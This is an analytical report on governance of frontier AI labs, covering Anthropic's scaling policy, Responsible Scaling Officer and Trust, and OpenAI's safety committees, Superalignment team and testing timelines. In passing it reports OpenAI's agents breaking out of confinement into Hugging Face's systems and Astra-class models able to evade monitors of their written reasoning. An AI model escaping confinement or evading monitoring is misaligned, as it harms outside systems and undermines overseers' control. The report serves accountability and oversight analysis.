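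Much depends on the definition of "highly capable", which Anthropic has revised more than once. In February it meant that a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective on 8 July, requires either that Anthropic's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or that AI has plausibly doubled the rate of progress.

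Under the second test, AI could be responsible for half of all progress without the threshold counting as crossed. Suppose the easy discoveries had run out and progress would have fallen to half its former speed, but AI tools doubled it and so kept it steady. Anthropic explains that it wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration, and that a steady trend may continue. The argument is reasonable, but the definition also determines when Anthropic must get an outside review and when its promises to delay apply.

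### Promises to delay that depend on competitors

An appendix to the policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. | It will delay development and release as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. |
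| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. | It will delay as needed until its own protection is at least as good as theirs. |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost. | It will make a significant effort to match the safeguard, but will not necessarily delay. |

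None of these covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. If Anthropic and two rivals built highly capable models in the same month, and one rival had weak safeguards, Anthropic would not be ahead and its rivals would not all be careful, so it could release its model without breaking either promise to delay. Since version 3.1, the text has stated that Anthropic may also pause in situations the appendix doesn't cover, but any company is free to do that.

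Even where a promise applies, Anthropic has to know what its rivals are doing, and it concedes that it will often lack that information. To invoke the first promise, an RSO would need clear evidence that competitors were well behind, and competitors have good reason to keep their progress secret.

The policy includes a check for a close race. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. The Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic, elects most of the board. It has sign-off, the third of the five levels of authority, only for this argument. The policy doesn't specify who judges whether the argument played a "major role". If the chief executive and the RSO do, they can avoid needing the Trust's approval by relying on a different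 argument.

### The dispute over version 3

Critics say that Anthropic dropped a binding promise when it became hard to keep. The timing supports them to some extent. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote in its log that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached the next research threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Two weeks later it replaced the policy. In the 2025 version, Anthropic had already said it might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. But in the 2026 version it admits that the situation it was most worried about, in which a careful lab stops while careless ones carry on, had not yet arisen.

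However, the next threshold would not have been very hard to meet. It required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic had just published a report on that subject for Claude Opus 4.6. The harder requirements came at higher thresholds, so Anthropic seems to have acted before the promise became very demanding.

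Anthropic's first reason for the change is that the thresholds proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were still unclear. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Its second reason is that one company may be unable to meet the highest requirements. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which calls its own top level of security for AI models "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its own higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

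*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change from inside the company, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that the text had always warned that key commitments might be dropped if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. It accepts, though, that readers could easily get the impression that the company was binding itself irrevocably. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, researchers at the research organisation GovAI also side with Anthropic, with reservations. They prefer honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep. But they note that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself, and worry that other labs will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

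Ambiguity is the weaker of Anthropic's two reasons, because the old policy handled ambiguous tests by assuming the worst and adding the safeguards, and this worked in May 2025. The point about impossible requirements is much stronger, because an officer who has to certify that the company has met a standard nobody can meet will either stop the company altogether or learn to sign things that aren't true. Even so, Anthropic could have kept firm release conditions for the safeguards within its own power. It did keep the ASL-3 protections, but for more dangerous models it promises little beyond applying those protections more widely, doing research and publishing reports.

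### The Responsible Scaling Officer

Version 3.4 lists six duties for the RSO. The officer proposes changes to the policy, approves "relevant" decisions to develop or deploy models, and checks that major contracts are consistent with the policy. The officer also oversees how staff carry out the policy, including whether they have enough resources, handles reports of possible breaches, and makes judgement calls on what the policy means. The 2025 text made the RSO responsible for "reducing catastrophic risk" and required the officer to notify the board promptly of serious breaches. In 2026 the RSO became responsible for implementing the policy instead, and the duty to notify the board passed to the company as a whole.

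Anthropic had named two people as RSO by October 2024, both co-founders with another senior job. Sam McCandlish held the post first, while he was chief technology officer. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, succeeded him that month. The policy does not say whom the RSO reports to, but a chief science officer would normally answer to the chief executive.

A chief executive will find it harder to ignore or dismiss a co-founder than a newly hired head of safety, so a co-founder may have a good deal of authority in the role. Kaplan also understands the models. But as chief science officer, he helps to build the models he has to judge, so he has something to lose from a delay. Each co-founder also owns about 240 million shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. That is roughly 1.4% of the company, although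 the founders have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings.

The most important gap in the text is that it gives the final decision to "the CEO and RSO" without specifying what happens if they disagree about releasing a model. If a release needs both approvals, the RSO has a veto that the chief executive cannot override, but if the chief executive prevails, the RSO has only a required review. The first reading fits the wording better, since the RSO's duties include approving decisions. However, under the 2025 text, staff were to settle ambiguities by following the judgement of the RSO "or" the chief executive, which does not resolve a disagreement between the two. The policy also does not specify who appoints the RSO or who can dismiss them. Meta's privacy officers are better protected from dismissal, because only a majority of an independent board committee can remove them.

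Anthropic could close the gap by adding two sentences to its policy. One would require both approvals for a release and send any disagreement to the board, which would record the reasons for its decision. The other would let only the board remove the Responsible Scaling Officer.

Other staff provide a partial check. Anthropic must show the full Risk Report to at least 200 employees, so many expert colleagues would see a weak report that the RSO had approved. Until July 2026, the rule covered all staff with ordinary clearance. Employees can report suspected breaches anonymously, and since version 3.0 they have been able to choose a recipient other than the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, one of the recipients must be a board member.

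### The Long-Term Benefit Trust and the share listing

The chief executive and the RSO propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The two people constrained by the policy therefore can't change it alone, but they decide which changes reach the board. The Trust has only an advisory role in most changes.

The Trust's main power is to elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five trustees who hold this power through a special class of shares and choose their own successors. The number of directors they can elect grew in stages. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers. This stops executives from picking a friendly reviewer. Under version 3.0,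 they only had to consult the Trust.

The Trust can lose its majority on the board if a director it elected leaves. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, an analysis by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong (loops, 2026), reports that the board had seven seats in early October 2026 and that the Trust elected four of them. But one of the four had been empty since May. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by other shareholders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who could break a tie. If the board had split along those lines over a change to the policy, Amodei's side would have won. The Trust could have prevented this by filling the seat.

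On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public and list them on Nasdaq. Under the preliminary prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), the Trust keeps its right to elect and remove a majority of directors, but the seven co-founders receive a single joint share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The founders use this share to elect the remaining directors, whom ordinary and preferred shareholders previously elected. Lichtenberg explains that if most of the founders cannot agree, their share follows the public shareholders' vote. The share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders in the arrangement.

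Public investors who want faster releases therefore cannot vote out the board or restrain the founders. The chief executive is one of the seven, and so is the RSO while a co-founder holds that post. Employees other than the founders receive another class of share, which carries votes on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator on AI who read the prospectus closely, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If so, people who run the company and profit from its releases hold part of the power to override Anthropic's most independent body. Before the filing, it was hard for outsiders to judge how the Trust's rules deal with such a conflict, because Anthropic had not published the trust agreement.

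The Trust would also need to recognise when an RSO was right to refuse a release. In October 2026 its four members were the head of a health charity, the head of a national-security think tank, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees without a technical background may find their right to order an outside review more useful than Anthropic's regular briefings, because it lets them get an expert opinion. They would have to ask early to affect a particular release, though, since the policy doesn't require Anthropic to wait for the review.

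## Giving a board committee power over releases: OpenAI

At OpenAI, chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates decides on releases, but the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), to which he doesn't belong, can stop them. The SSC has a clearer written power to refuse a release than anyone at Google or Anthropic. Anthropic's board usually has no vote on releases. The SSC acts at the end of a fairly long process, so it depends on what the people before it test, write down and pass on.

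### From test results to a release decision

OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. It sets two capability thresholds in each area, High and Critical. Before a release, staff run automated tests and summarise the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model has reached a threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report on how the harm could happen, how well the protections work and how much risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of OpenAI leaders from several departments, reviews both reports.

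| Step | Who acts | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Staff test the model and write the reports. | The SAG can ask for deeper tests, and it can interpret the results differently. |
| Assessment | The SAG judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, then makes a recommendation. Its chair makes any final decision for the group. | The chief executive or a delegate can reject the recommendation. |
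| Decision | The chief executive or a delegate decides whether to release the model and accepts any remaining risk. | The board can reverse the decision. The SSC can require more safeguards or halt the release. |
| Oversight | The SSC reviews decisions and can demand reports. | No manager can. The published terms don't specify whether the full nonprofit board can. |

The SAG has many duties but little independence. The chief executive or his delegate appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. Either can also decide without the group, because under the framework the SAG cannot "filibuster". Its authority is therefore stronger than advice but weaker than a required review. The clause keeps a slow committee from blocking a release by doing nothing, but a deadline would have done that too, without letting the chief executive skip the review.

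Suppose the SAG finds that users can easily get round the filters on a model at the High level for hacking, and recommends three more weeks of work. Under the framework, OpenAI can't release such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but Altman makes the final decision and could conclude that the existing filters were sufficient. OpenAI would keep a record of the SAG's reasoning, and employees could request a summary. The company also promises to publish its reasons for major releases, but it doesn't have to disclose that Altman rejected the SAG's recommendation.

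The SAG has more control over which models need a review. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the SAG decides. At Meta, by contrast, the product team decides whether to ask for a manual privacy review.

OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its own model better protected than the competitor's. Google DeepMind can also take a competitor's release into account, but OpenAI's public announcement would give its critics a chance to object.

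### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board once used a much larger power, dismissing the chief executive, but failed to make the dismissal last. In November 2023 OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit subsidiary, and the nonprofit's directors could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire him and any colleagues who followed, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Within five days the directors had agreed to take him back, and most of those who had voted against him left the board.

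According to OpenAI's summary, the law firm WilmerHale investigated Altman's dismissal for the new board and concluded in March 2024 that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused it. But Helen Toner, a director at the time of the dismissal, said in a podcast interview that May that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions. The journalist Keach Hagey later reported one example in the Wall Street Journal: Altman had told the board that a safety panel run jointly with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, when it had approved only one.

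If these accounts are right, the directors had formal authority to remove the chief executive but couldn't rely on him to tell them whether a product had passed its safety review. They also had no convenient way to act on a smaller concern. A board is more likely to succeed in halting one release than in removing a chief executive, because nobody loses a job and employees have much less reason to walk out.

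### From a right of reversal to a separate committee

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, a month after Sam Altman was fired and reinstated as CEO. Under it, the company's leaders decided on releases and the board could reverse their decisions. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) was to send its reports to the leaders and the board at the same time, so the directors would not have to depend on Altman to learn what they said.

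In May 2024, OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), shortly after the break-up of the Superalignment team, which had studied how to control AI much more capable than existing systems. The committee's first members were Bret Taylor, the board's chairman; Adam D'Angelo; Nicole Seligman; and Sam Altman, the chief executive. They had 90 days to review the company's safety processes and make recommendations. With Altman as a member, the committee could hardly act as a check on his decisions.

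In September 2024 OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee a permanent oversight committee, and Sam Altman was no longer a member. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency. OpenAI said that its leaders would brief the committee on major models and that the committee could delay a release until the company had addressed the committee's concerns.

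Under the framework's current version, dated April 2025, the committee gets "visibility into processes" and can demand reports. This is a step back from receiving every SAG report automatically, because the committee must now know there is something worth asking about before it can request a report.

### The agreements with California and Delaware

Until October 2025, OpenAI's board could have abolished the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) at will. That changed when OpenAI sought to restructure. It first proposed to end the nonprofit's supervision of the for-profit side. The attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it operates, have powers to protect charitable assets, and both reviewed the plan. OpenAI then agreed to leave the nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

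The attorneys general attached conditions to their consent. The first, in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), requires the company's directors to consider only its mission when they decide safety and security issues. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". For example, they would have to ignore the loss of $100 million in sales from a three-week delay, which directors of an ordinary company could weigh against the danger.

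This is an unusually strict rule, but a director who favours a release can still argue that it serves the mission, for example because scientists or patients may need the model, or because a delay may give the lead to a less careful competitor. The rule also applies to decisions by the company's board and by members of the SSC. It is less clear that the rule binds Altman when he approves a release as chief executive.

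Under the second condition, the SSC can require measures to reduce risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if the model is below the thresholds in OpenAI's framework. The SSC could therefore stop a release because of a danger that nobody foresaw when writing the framework. This would be much harder for a reviewer who had to point to a breach of the rules. Meta's privacy committee has no comparable power.

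The California agreement also requires a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. That sounds like a requirement for the committee to sign off on releases, but the power to halt a release is a veto. If the company told the committee on Friday about a release planned for Monday, a sign-off rule would make the release wait for the committee's answer, while a veto would let it go ahead unless the committee objected. OpenAI must give the contract to the attorney general but has not published it, so outsiders can't tell which rule applies.

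It is also unclear how far the committee can intervene before a release. It oversees "model development and deployment", but the strongest measure the agreement mentions is halting a release. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, for example, there was no release to halt. If the committee had known of the problem, it could presumably have required stronger confinement of the agents.

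The other conditions mostly protect the committee's independence. The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and its chair can't be a director of the company. He may attend all of the company's board meetings and receives all the information its directors regularly get. The company must lend the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board decides any disagreement about what is reasonable. Within a year, the nonprofit's board had to have a second director who wasn't also on the company's board. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists largely the same commitments.

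OpenAI cannot end the California agreement alone, and a San Francisco court would settle any dispute. The nonprofit has to notify the attorney general before it makes any material change to the committee's authority, but it does not need the attorney general's consent. OpenAI also agreed that the committee "will continue to have" the power to halt releases, so California would have a good argument in court if the nonprofit took that power away.

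### Kolter's testimony

In May 2026, Kolter described the committee's use of these powers when he testified in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had brought against the company and Altman. He said the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that "many other times" it had asked for information before its final review and the wait for an answer had delayed the model. He also said that nobody had pushed back.

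Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the trial transcript. The campaign regards the restructuring as "a major loss for the public" but finds this part of the record encouraging. The transcript is better evidence of launch authority than anything in the platform cases. Twitter's trust-and-safety team could also ask questions about the paid badge, but its questions didn't delay the launch.

The informal delays may be better evidence of the SSC's power than the two formal requests. If a question from the SSC delays a model, the company must be waiting for the SSC to finish its review. In practice, the SSC seems to have had something close to sign-off, at least for the models Kolter had in mind.

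OpenAI had an interest in showing the court that its nonprofit was still in charge, and Kolter had an interest in showing that his committee mattered. In the passages quoted, he did not identify the models or say how long the delays lasted. Altman may not have pushed back because he accepts the committee's authority, or because the delays were short and cost the company little. The evidence of the committee's power would be much stronger if it had stopped a valuable release for two months against Altman's wishes.

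### Part-time directors and overlapping boards

Not For Private Gain's September 2026 assessment is less favourable about the committee's ability to find problems for itself. The committee's members are all part-time directors. The campaign found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the company, although the nonprofit had hired people to give away money. The nonprofit also had no chief executive. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the same trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization".

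There is a reasonable case for Taylor's division of labour. The company has the models, the computers and the people who know how to test them, and a nonprofit would waste a great deal of money duplicating them. Directors of most companies are part-time too, but they usually have internal auditors of the kind that Schuett recommends for AI labs. The SSC needs a few people who can read the SAG's reports, talk to the testers and warn Kolter when a summary leaves something out, though it doesn't need a laboratory.

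OpenAI's nonprofit could probably get such people without a dispute, since its board makes the final decision on what support it reasonably needs from the company. If the committee really has no staff, the nonprofit's directors share the blame with the company's managers.

Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the committee about the failures to confine OpenAI's agents that preceded the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing its investigation of the break-in. That is a proper job for a board committee, but it began only after the damage was done.

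Accounts also differ on the state of the staff the committee relies on. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Even if OpenAI is right, a reorganisation could change who writes the reports and whom they answer to, so the committee should know the details.

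The overlap between the boards is a more basic problem. The nonprofit is supposed to control the company, and it alone appoints the company's directors, though its right to dismiss them is "non-exclusive", according to Not For Private Gain's November update. Until September 2026, however, Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit's board who wasn't also a director of the company. If the company had defied the committee, the nonprofit's directors would have had to discipline a board made up almost entirely of themselves.

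Some directors have other ties to OpenAI's business. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year under the agreements, reports that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman and D'Angelo both owned shares. None of this shows that a director has put money ahead of safety. But it means that much depends on directors following the rule against considering financial interests, and outsiders can't see what directors are thinking when they vote.

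OpenAI met the requirement for a second separate director on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, by appointing Paul Christiano to the nonprofit's board and the SSC. Christiano is an AI safety researcher who helped develop the method of training models from human feedback. *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that the appointment met the requirement but calls it the bare minimum, because nine of the 11 directors still serve on both boards.

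That is fair as a comment on the board, but the appointment matters more for the committee, because it gives Kolter a colleague who has deep technical knowledge and is clearly willing to criticise the industry. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at roughly 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to make the risk acceptable. He was encouraged by how seriously the committee's other members and OpenAI's leaders took the issue, but he wanted the world to judge the company by behaviour that outsiders can verify.

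OpenAI does not yet meet that test. It has not published the contract or the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the SSC's powers. Under the California agreement, the company must report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. It had not published its first report by September 2026, when Not For Private Gain asked it to include when and how the SSC had used its authority, what staff the SSC had, and how the SSC learned of safety incidents. Publishing the length of each delay and the reason for it would be a good start, and OpenAI could withhold technical details that might help an attacker.

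### Two frameworks with different rules

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its duties under a California law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. It is meant to work alongside the Preparedness Framework, but the two differ on internal use and on who decides.

The Preparedness Framework covers major new agents even if only OpenAI's own staff will use them. A model at the High level for hacking needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use, and a model at the Critical level in any area needs safeguards during development. The rule is looser for a model at the High level for biological weapons. OpenAI must secure it against theft, but needs safeguards against misuse only before an external release.

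The newer framework mainly covers models that OpenAI has released. It also applies to internal use "in some cases", namely where the risk comes from a model getting round human oversight. That seems to include an agent that breaks out of its test environment, but it may not include a model that stays under control and greatly speeds up OpenAI's research.

The Preparedness Framework is much clearer than the newer framework about who makes decisions. Under it, the SAG assesses thresholds and safeguards, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. Under the newer framework's rules on accepting risk, a model "may be approved" if the remaining risk is acceptable, but the rules don't specify who approves it. Recommendations from the SAG and outside experts inform the written justification "as available and appropriate". A future chief executive could therefore give the SAG a smaller role and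 still comply with those rules.

Not For Private Gain calls the newer Frontier Governance Framework "watered-down" and doubts OpenAI's commitment to the rules it omits. Its main concern is enforcement. OpenAI can face penalties in California for breaking the Frontier Governance Framework, whereas the Preparedness Framework, which has the clearest rules about who decides, is largely a voluntary promise.

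Calling the newer framework "watered-down" is not quite fair, however. It counts an incident as severe if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the older one starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer one also covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI removed from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. OpenAI says it will keep using and developing the older framework where its own practice goes beyond the law. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes testing and closely monitoring models during internal use, so the company has not limited its safeguards to released models.

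By September 2026 the Preparedness Framework was out of date. The version in force was 17 months old, although OpenAI had promised to review it at least once a year. It did not mention the new company, the SSC's power to halt a release or its place in the nonprofit. It also contained no safeguard standards for Critical models. Under the framework, OpenAI had to halt development of such models until it specified some, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

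On 18 August, OpenAI announced stronger safeguards in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was also rewriting the framework. Two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed its Astra model as Critical for hacking. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI was improvising the safeguards for Astra when it should have had standards ready.

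That order of events weakens the SAG in particular, because people who want a release can influence a standard that the company writes while preparing that release. A revised framework should set the standards for the next threshold before any model is close to it. It should also restore the December 2023 rule that the SAG's reports go to the directors and the chief executive at the same time, but send them to the SSC instead of the full board. The company should have to wait for the committee's answer.

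## Securing staff, computing power and testing time: OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but it relies on other people to find problems with the model. If those people have too little staff, computing power or time, the committee may never hear of a problem. In the earlier live-chat example, suppose a tester needed four days to discover that adults could reach children by giving a false age. If the company had allowed only two days for testing, the safety team would have had no reason to object to the launch, even with a veto that nobody could override.

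A company can therefore weaken its safety staff without overruling them. The best-known shortage of resources at an AI lab affected OpenAI's Superalignment team, which lasted less than a year even though the company had publicly promised it computing power.

### The promise of 20%

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, which would study how to control AI much more capable than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend). OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving the core technical problems in four years. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on "vast amounts of compute" (computing power).

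Computing power was therefore central to the plan, and OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike wrote at the time that this was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

The words "secured to date" made the promise much smaller than it sounded. Suppose a lab owns 100,000 chips and promises a fifth of them to a safety team. Once the lab owns 500,000 chips, it can keep its word by giving the team 20,000, which is only 4% of the total. Those chips would still support a lot of research, but the team would be trying to keep up with models trained on the other 480,000.

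The phrase "over the next four years" was even vaguer. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that, according to one person familiar with the team, nobody ever explained how to calculate the amount. The phrase could have meant 20% or 5% in each of the four years. In the hypothetical lab, 5% would be 5,000 chips, or 1% of the later total. The phrase could also have meant 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the rest in the fourth year, in which case nobody could have shown until 2027 that OpenAI had broken the promise. OpenAI also pledged the computing power to the problem rather than to the team, and expected many other teams to contribute.

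### Refused requests and the May 2024 departures

Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. It received far less through the ordinary budget, which the company revised every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budgets, but executives routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

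Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Five of them said the shortage got worse after Sam Altman's brief dismissal in November 2023. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, never came back to work. The sixth said the team had been short of chips from the start. The sources agreed that Sutskever had been the only member with enough standing among executives to argue successfully for chips. A safety team whose budget depends on one person's standing can lose that budget when the person falls out with the chief executive.

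OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in mid-May 2024. He said he was confident that the company would build safe AGI, according to Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. Leike resigned the same week and was much more critical, writing on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He added that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months, was sometimes "struggling for compute" and was finding it "harder and harder" to do the research. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

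Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied on 18 May. They thanked Leike and wrote that the company needed to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They did not know when future models would meet OpenAI's safety bar and wrote that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). They put more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical work about future ones.

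Altman and Brockman's reply did not mention the 20% promise. According to Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*, it listed "scalable oversight" (supervising AI on tasks that people find hard to judge) among the hard problems still to solve. Scalable oversight had been one of the first items in the Superalignment plan, so Altman and Brockman were calling for more of the kind of research that the disbanded team had done.

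### A research team without launch authority

The Superalignment team did not review products and had no power to approve or block releases. OpenAI's announcement distinguished the team's work from efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer. The team's dissolution is therefore not evidence that OpenAI overruled a reviewer or released a model it knew to be dangerous.

Lawfare went too far in concluding that the best explanation seemed to be that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. OpenAI had published its first Preparedness Framework only five months earlier, and its leaders may have thought that testing real models was a better use of scarce chips than research on superintelligence.

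The episode is still a bad sign for the people who do review releases, because they depend on the same executives for chips. The Superalignment team couldn't get what it asked for even though a co-founder led it and OpenAI had publicly promised it computing power, so testers without those advantages would probably do worse.

Neglecting research can also leave later reviewers without the methods they need. OpenAI's testers found signs that its 2026 Astra-class models could, when told to, evade the software that monitors their written reasoning, according to the system card (the report on tests and safeguards that a lab publishes with a model). The Superalignment team existed to study this sort of problem, though nobody can know whether more chips in 2023 would have prevented it.

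### Less time for tests

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, the month it disbanded Superalignment. The company's preparedness team had one week to evaluate the model. A team member, quoted anonymously in the Sun Journal, said that a week was enough to complete the tests but that the timing had been "squeezed". "This (was) just not the best way to do it," the member said, and the team was rethinking its approach. William Saunders, a research engineer who had resigned that February, described a wider pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates.

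OpenAI spokeswoman Lindsey Held answered that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she acknowledged that the launch was stressful. She also said that OpenAI held back some of the model's multimedia features, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the staff finished the planned tests, but a week leaves little time to follow up a strange result or repeat a test after engineers change the model.

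In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One current tester called this "reckless" and said OpenAI should be getting more cautious as its models improved.

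Testing can take fewer days without getting worse. Automated tests, which OpenAI's framework uses, can do in hours what once took people weeks, and a small update to a familiar model needs less testing than GPT-4 did. But some tests are hard to speed up. Outside experts need time to learn what a model can do, and Anthropic found that laboratory trials in biology are slow.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a July 2026 memo that "release cycles have come down greatly" because the company was training models much faster, WIRED reported. If a team that used to test two models a year has to test eight, each model gets a quarter of the staff time unless the company hires more people or automates more of the work.

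OpenAI can still make time when it sees a serious enough danger. *Path to Astra* describes how the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested safeguards. That is encouraging, but most of the delay could have been spent building safeguards. It doesn't show how long testers had with the finished model, which is what should be compared with GPT-4o's one week.

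### Departures and reorganisations

Safety staff kept leaving after Leike did. In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned that April, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained. He didn't think those who left had coordinated, and said it was "just people sort of individually giving up".

OpenAI also kept reorganising. It closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. It disbanded the Mission Alignment team, a successor to Superalignment, in February 2026 after 16 months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026). That team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and later left the company. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of safety teams, left in July, and that the head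 of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left after less than a year in the job.

The most important change for launches also came in July 2026, when Johannes Heidecke announced he was leaving after two years as head of safety systems. His work included testing for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety, and made Saachi Jain interim head of safety systems. Chen told staff that safety would get "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions".

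Earlier involvement would help the testers, but critics argued that a safety team inside the research department has less leverage to delay or block a product. If researchers want to move on and the testers want another two weeks, Glaese can now decide herself. The dispute might never reach the chief executive or the board committee, and nobody outside the department would have a record of it.

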